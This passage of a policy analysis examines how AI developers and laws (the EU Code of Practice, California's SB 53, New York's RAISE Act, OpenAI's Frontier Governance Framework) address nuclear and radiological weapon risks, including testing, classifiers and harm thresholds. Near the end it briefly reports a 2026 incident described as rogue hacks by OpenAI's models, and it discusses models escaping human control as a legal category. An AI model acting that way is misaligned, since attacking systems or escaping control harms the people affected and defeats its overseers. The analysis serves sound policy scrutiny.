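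It is unclear whether the NNSA kept testing Claude in 2026. In August 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was continuing to work with the agency on evaluations. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy doesn't mention the NNSA, so it doesn't require Anthropic to continue that work. Testing may well have continued without the public knowing, since Anthropic never published the results.

Similarly, Anthropic's policy contains no specific commitment to keep its experimental nuclear classifier running. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it made that promise under the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

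A failure in Anthropic's biological classifiers shows why such commitments matter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on the company's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. The public found out because Anthropic disclosed the gap in the chemical and biological weapons section of its Risk Report. If the nuclear classifier had a similar gap, the policy would not clearly require Anthropic to report it.

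### Government testing for other developers

Anthropic meant its work with the NNSA to be an example for other companies. It promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that any developer could build a similar classifier in partnership with the agency. A shared list of warning signs would be particularly useful to companies that can't afford nuclear specialists, though it would help less with models that people download.

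The Frontier Model Forum also has a program on nuclear risks, the AI-Nuclear Workstream, which brings together member companies and outside experts on nuclear security, nonproliferation and disarmament. The group publishes material from the program only after experts have reviewed it, partly because a paper on how AI might help someone build a nuclear weapon could itself suggest ways to do it. This precaution is reasonable, but it means outsiders can learn little about what the companies have agreed on or found.

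The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, is the main US government body for testing commercial AI models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In November 2024, the institute set up a task force called TRAINS to coordinate government research and testing on AI and national security, including radiological and nuclear security. The Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories were among the first members.

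In principle, a task force like this suits nuclear testing better than separate deals between one agency and one company. The same cleared experts could give several companies' models the same tasks, which would allow the first fair comparison of their nuclear abilities. Companies would also not have to negotiate their own access to the laboratories. But the task force's mandate isn't evidence that any particular model has been tested this way.

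Even with better disclosure, government testing would be limited because the arrangement left Anthropic to decide how to respond to the results. The NNSA can only judge how much a model would help someone build a weapon. Anthropic's policy used to include a nuclear threshold, which committed the company to act if a model crossed it. Since February 2026, the policy has not required any specific step in response to a worrying NNSA result.

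## Laws that name all four weapon types and OpenAI's 2026 response

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic could leave nuclear and radiological weapons out of their thresholds because they wrote their own frameworks. Lawmakers in Europe and California named all four CBRN weapon types in their rules. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document to comply with both sets of rules. OpenAI listed nuclear and radiological weapons there among the risks it covers, but did not set a threshold for them.

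### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, so it must show compliance another way.

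The Commission published the code on July 10, 2025, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2. The Commission's power to fine companies for breaking them began a year later.

An appendix to the code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that signatories must always consider. The first is "enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents". A model contributes to this risk if it makes such attacks much easier to carry out or much more harmful. The definition covers "materials" as well as weapons, and every stage from design and acquisition to use, so help with stealing a radioactive source would count even if nobody had built a device yet.

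For each of the four risks, a signatory has to do the following before it releases a new model:

1. Write scenarios of how the harm could happen.
2. Test the model with state-of-the-art methods, and normally have qualified outsiders test it too.
3. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in words or numbers.
4. Compare the model with risk tiers based on capability. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
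5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and hold the model back if it isn't.
6. Send the results to the EU's AI Office, with at least five random samples from each relevant test.

Companies can skip some of this work for a model that is no more capable or dangerous than one they have already assessed. They may also use other criteria instead of tiers for some risks, but not for the four the code names.

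A company therefore can't remove nuclear weapons from the European list by arguing that the risk is hard to measure or that materials are scarce, though those arguments could still lower its estimate of the risk's probability. The code also partly addresses the problem of secrecy by listing "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its examples of suitable tests. These tests measure unclassified abilities that probably accompany the secret ones. If a company searches early and still can't find qualified outsiders, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

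The public sees much less of this than the AI Office does. Companies have to publish summaries only when they are needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive details.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

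The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines in two parts (AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). First, the model must play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures "more than 50 people", or that destroys or damages property worth more than $1 billion. Second, in that incident the model must give "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing any of the four types of CBRN weapon, carry out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escape human control.

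The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty figures and the weapons assistance side by side, as if either were enough to make a risk catastrophic. But under the statute, a model that gave expert help with a small dirty bomb would not pose a catastrophic risk unless the attack could also cause enough harm.

The definition also excludes information that anyone could find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. That exclusion might cover most of Gemini 3 Pro's nuclear answers, which Google DeepMind found generally accurate and actionable but said added little to what was on the web. An answer that arranged scattered facts from a hundred papers in a useful order would be a harder case, because each fact would be public but the finished answer might not exist anywhere else. No court appears to have decided whether such an answer counts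 as available in a substantially similar form.

The law's definition covers four weapon types, but the legislature's introduction to the law gives only AI-enabled hacking, "biological attacks" and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risks. Biden's 2023 executive order likewise covered all four types in its binding text but emphasized one in its explanation.

California requires much less testing than the EU code. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it sets thresholds and how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must publish a summary of the assessments it made under the framework, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't list the tests a company must run. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes it for not requiring developers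 to mitigate the risks they find. The law does require developers to carry out any mitigations they promise in their frameworks, but it lets them choose which mitigations to include.

Under this law, a developer may redact details to protect national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions where possible and keeps the full text for five years. OpenAI could therefore publish a nuclear assessment with most of the findings removed, which makes secrecy a weak reason for publishing nothing.

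California's list of weapons is also fairly stable. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department isn't required to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so removing nuclear weapons from the list would take a new act of the legislature.

### New York and the federal government

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also named all four weapon types. Its casualty threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries was somewhat higher than California's, and it had a similar alternative threshold of $1 billion in damage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it also required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer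 to SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts New York and Illinois among the states that followed California's approach.

Federal policy names these weapons but puts fewer duties on developers. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as explosives. It assigns the evaluation of these risks to government agencies working with companies, and doesn't require developers to publish a nuclear threshold or test result.

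A proposed national framework could also override state AI laws before anything comparable is ready, a concern raised by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The Institute noted that even CBRN capability lacks "agreed evaluation methods", and that the proposal would leave a government center to develop them later with the companies it would evaluate. If Congress overrode SB 53, the duty to cover nuclear weapons could disappear before officials had decided how to test for them.

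### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the document as applying "relevant parts" of its existing approach to specific legal obligations. The document is the framework that California's SB 53 requires, but it is only a public summary of the framework that OpenAI gives the EU's AI Office.

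OpenAI lists CBRN as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its definition closely follows the European wording, including the references to accidents and materials. OpenAI also says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN risks and won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Read literally, this commits OpenAI to more than the Preparedness Framework does, because an unacceptable nuclear risk could now stop a release.

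But the tiers that OpenAI uses to judge the risk don't describe nuclear or radiological help.

| Tier | What the model can do | Weapon types in the description | Closest level in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers minimal advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | None named | Below High |
| 2 | Gives novices meaningful help toward known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Biological and chemical | High |
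| 3 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a regulated or new biological threat without a human | Biological, apart from the general phrase "novel threat vector" | Critical |

The general phrase in Tier 3 might cover a new kind of radiological weapon, although OpenAI's only example is a biological agent. An ordinary dirty bomb or a nuclear weapon of a known design wouldn't be new.

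A model that could guide an untrained person through most of the planning for a dirty bomb, far beyond what a search engine offers, would fit none of the tiers on OpenAI's scale, even though the category's name includes radiological weapons. The model would provide more than the minimal advantage in Tier 1. Tier 2 covers only biological and chemical threats, and a dirty bomb is too familiar for Tier 3.

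OpenAI repeats its April 2025 reasons for leaving out nuclear and radiological weapons almost word for word, and still gives no separate reason for radiological weapons. It promises to keep researching both types and to consult national security officials, but sets no deadline. OpenAI reported no findings from this research in the thirteen months after April 2025, a period of rapid AI progress.

OpenAI writes, more candidly than in the earlier document, that it "principally" builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats. Its later system cards confirm this.

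### Two thresholds for harm

OpenAI now uses two definitions of severe harm. In the Frontier Governance Framework, severe harm includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of "property damages or losses", from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, because the Frontier Governance Framework reflects the law and the Preparedness Framework reflects the company's own priorities.

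A hypothetical dirty bomb attack in a business district might cause $5 billion in total losses but no deaths or serious injuries. Under the Preparedness Framework, that harm would not be close to severe. If the minimum is taken as $200 billion, the losses would be one-fortieth of the threshold.

The $5 billion is five times California's figure, but the statute counts only damage to or loss of property. It defines property as "tangible or intangible" and gives no method for valuing the damage. The hypothetical losses might break down as follows.

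| Loss | Amount | Does it count under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and repairing contaminated buildings | $0.6 billion | Very likely, as damage to property |
| Buildings that the city has to demolish | $0.2 billion | Yes, as loss of property |
| Lower value of buildings after cleanup | $0.7 billion | Arguable |
| Income that closed businesses lose | $2.3 billion | Doubtful, though some might be damage to intangible property such as goodwill |
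| Evacuation, emergency services and temporary housing | $1.2 billion | Probably not |

The first two rows total $0.8 billion, below the threshold, but adding the lower value of the buildings brings the total to $1.5 billion, above it. Whether a $5 billion attack is catastrophic under California law could therefore depend on a lawyer's view of property prices.

OpenAI's own wording could be broader, because OpenAI doesn't say whether "property" applies to "losses" as well as "damages". If it does, the result is the same as under the statute. If not, all $5 billion count.

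OpenAI's casualty figure is narrower than California's because it mentions only deaths, while the law also counts serious injuries. Going by the count of 12 deaths and 54 severe injuries, the 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway would pass California's threshold, with 66 people harmed, but fall far short of OpenAI's stated threshold of 50 deaths. However, OpenAI writes that its definition "includes" such risks, so the figures may not be exhaustive, and it says elsewhere that it covers catastrophic risks as California defines them.

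The best reason for leaving dirty bombs off OpenAI's voluntary list, that one device wouldn't do enough harm, is much weaker as a reason for leaving them out of a legal assessment. Sandia's estimates of 800 to 1,500 deaths, nearly all from the evacuation, probably fall short of the Preparedness Framework's threshold. But they are at least 16 times California's threshold, assuming that evacuation deaths count as deaths to which the model contributed. The damage estimates of $24 billion and $30 billion are also far above the legal threshold of $1 billion, though they include losses that may not count as property damage.

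In the hypothetical attack, passing the harm threshold would not be enough. The model would also have to give expert-level help that wasn't already public in a similar form, and the risk would have to be foreseeable and material. A chatbot that repeated a published safety manual would not meet the definition even if the losses were $50 billion.

California's law can miss serious incidents outside this category too. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) wrote for the news site Mission Local about the attack by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026. Under the statute, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, although other kinds of incident can qualify on different grounds. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked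 California that August to strengthen the law.

### Whether OpenAI's tiers meet the duty to assess

OpenAI has a reasonable argument that its tiers satisfy the literal wording of the EU code. The code treats CBRN as one risk and requires tiers for that risk as a whole, not for each type of weapon. OpenAI has three tiers and hasn't placed any model at the biology level that corresponds to the highest tier. The code also requires tiers to be measurable, so a nuclear tier might break that rule if OpenAI really can't measure nuclear assistance.

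The AI Office may also have seen more than the public has. A full European framework must include estimates of when the company's models will reach higher tiers. The public document has none, so the confidential version presumably contains material that OpenAI left out of the public one, which could include a nuclear assessment.

The code's purpose counts against OpenAI. Signatories agree to set "appropriate" tiers, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing the risk. A scale that can't register a large increase in help with radiological weapons doesn't seem suitable for a category that includes them. The code also calls for interpreting its terms in light of their purpose and taking precautions where the science doesn't yet allow a complete assessment.

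The difficulty of measuring nuclear and radiological risks is also a weak excuse for excluding them. OpenAI already uses unclassified nuclear and radiological questions as a rough proxy, and it could make them harder. It could also remove the words "biological or chemical" from Tier 2 and explain which parts it can measure only roughly.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reads the code as requiring providers to "always assess" the four named risks. CSET doesn't discuss whether a company may assess CBRN mainly through biology. A biology test is poor evidence about nuclear weapons, so if OpenAI has no other assessment, it has difficulty showing that it estimated the nuclear risk at all.

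OpenAI's position is stronger under California's law. The statute requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the thresholds it uses, but leaves the choice of thresholds to the company, so an honest description may comply even if the approach is weak. OpenAI names the nuclear and radiological risks, admits that its safeguards mainly address other threats, and explains why.

OpenAI's response arguably still falls short of SB 53, which defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", because a promise of future research is not a protocol. OpenAI might reply that nuclear assistance isn't a "foreseeable and material" risk, so the law doesn't require it to do anything. Its own document weakens that reply because it uses the same phrase to define the risks it covers and then lists all four weapon types.

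OpenAI probably meets California's minimal requirement for a framework, but its public document falls short of the EU code. Only the AI Office can tell whether the confidential version meets it. No regulator appears to have published a view on whether tiers for biological and chemical weapons can substitute for tiers for radiological and nuclear weapons.

In an August 2025 letter to California, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The enacted law lets the state accept equivalent federal incident-reporting rules, but signing the EU code doesn't exempt a developer from publishing its own framework.

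### The missing risk tiers

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a September 2026 dispute over whether OpenAI uses the tiers at all. OpenAI had promised to assign each new model a tier in every risk category. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused it of assigning none to the preview of GPT-5.6, the finished GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

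OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and pointed to its system cards. It also said the Frontier Governance Framework explained how OpenAI's existing practices fit the law.

This reply is partly convincing for biology and chemistry. Tier 2 is nearly identical to High, so a reader who knows that Astra was treated as High can work out its tier. The reader can't do this for nuclear and radiological weapons, because the Preparedness Framework has no level for them and Astra's system card gives no capability results. The Midas Project's complaint focused on loss of control, but the same problem applies here.

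Publishing the missing tiers might make the nuclear gap harder to see. "CBRN: Tier 2" would appear to rate all four weapon types, although OpenAI would have based it on biology tests. A useful entry would give separate results for each type, or state that OpenAI hadn't assessed two of them.

In February, the Midas Project had already accused OpenAI of breaking the law over a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) quoted a representative of California's attorney general as saying the department was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". Only the attorney general can bring a case under these provisions. The penalty for a large developer is up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for OpenAI, but a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules could hurt it more by damaging its reputation.

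*Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, lists the level of detail required in frameworks among the choices California has yet to make. If officials asked developers for a threshold or a reasoned assessment for each weapon type in the statute, OpenAI would have to do more than repeat its 2025 paragraph.
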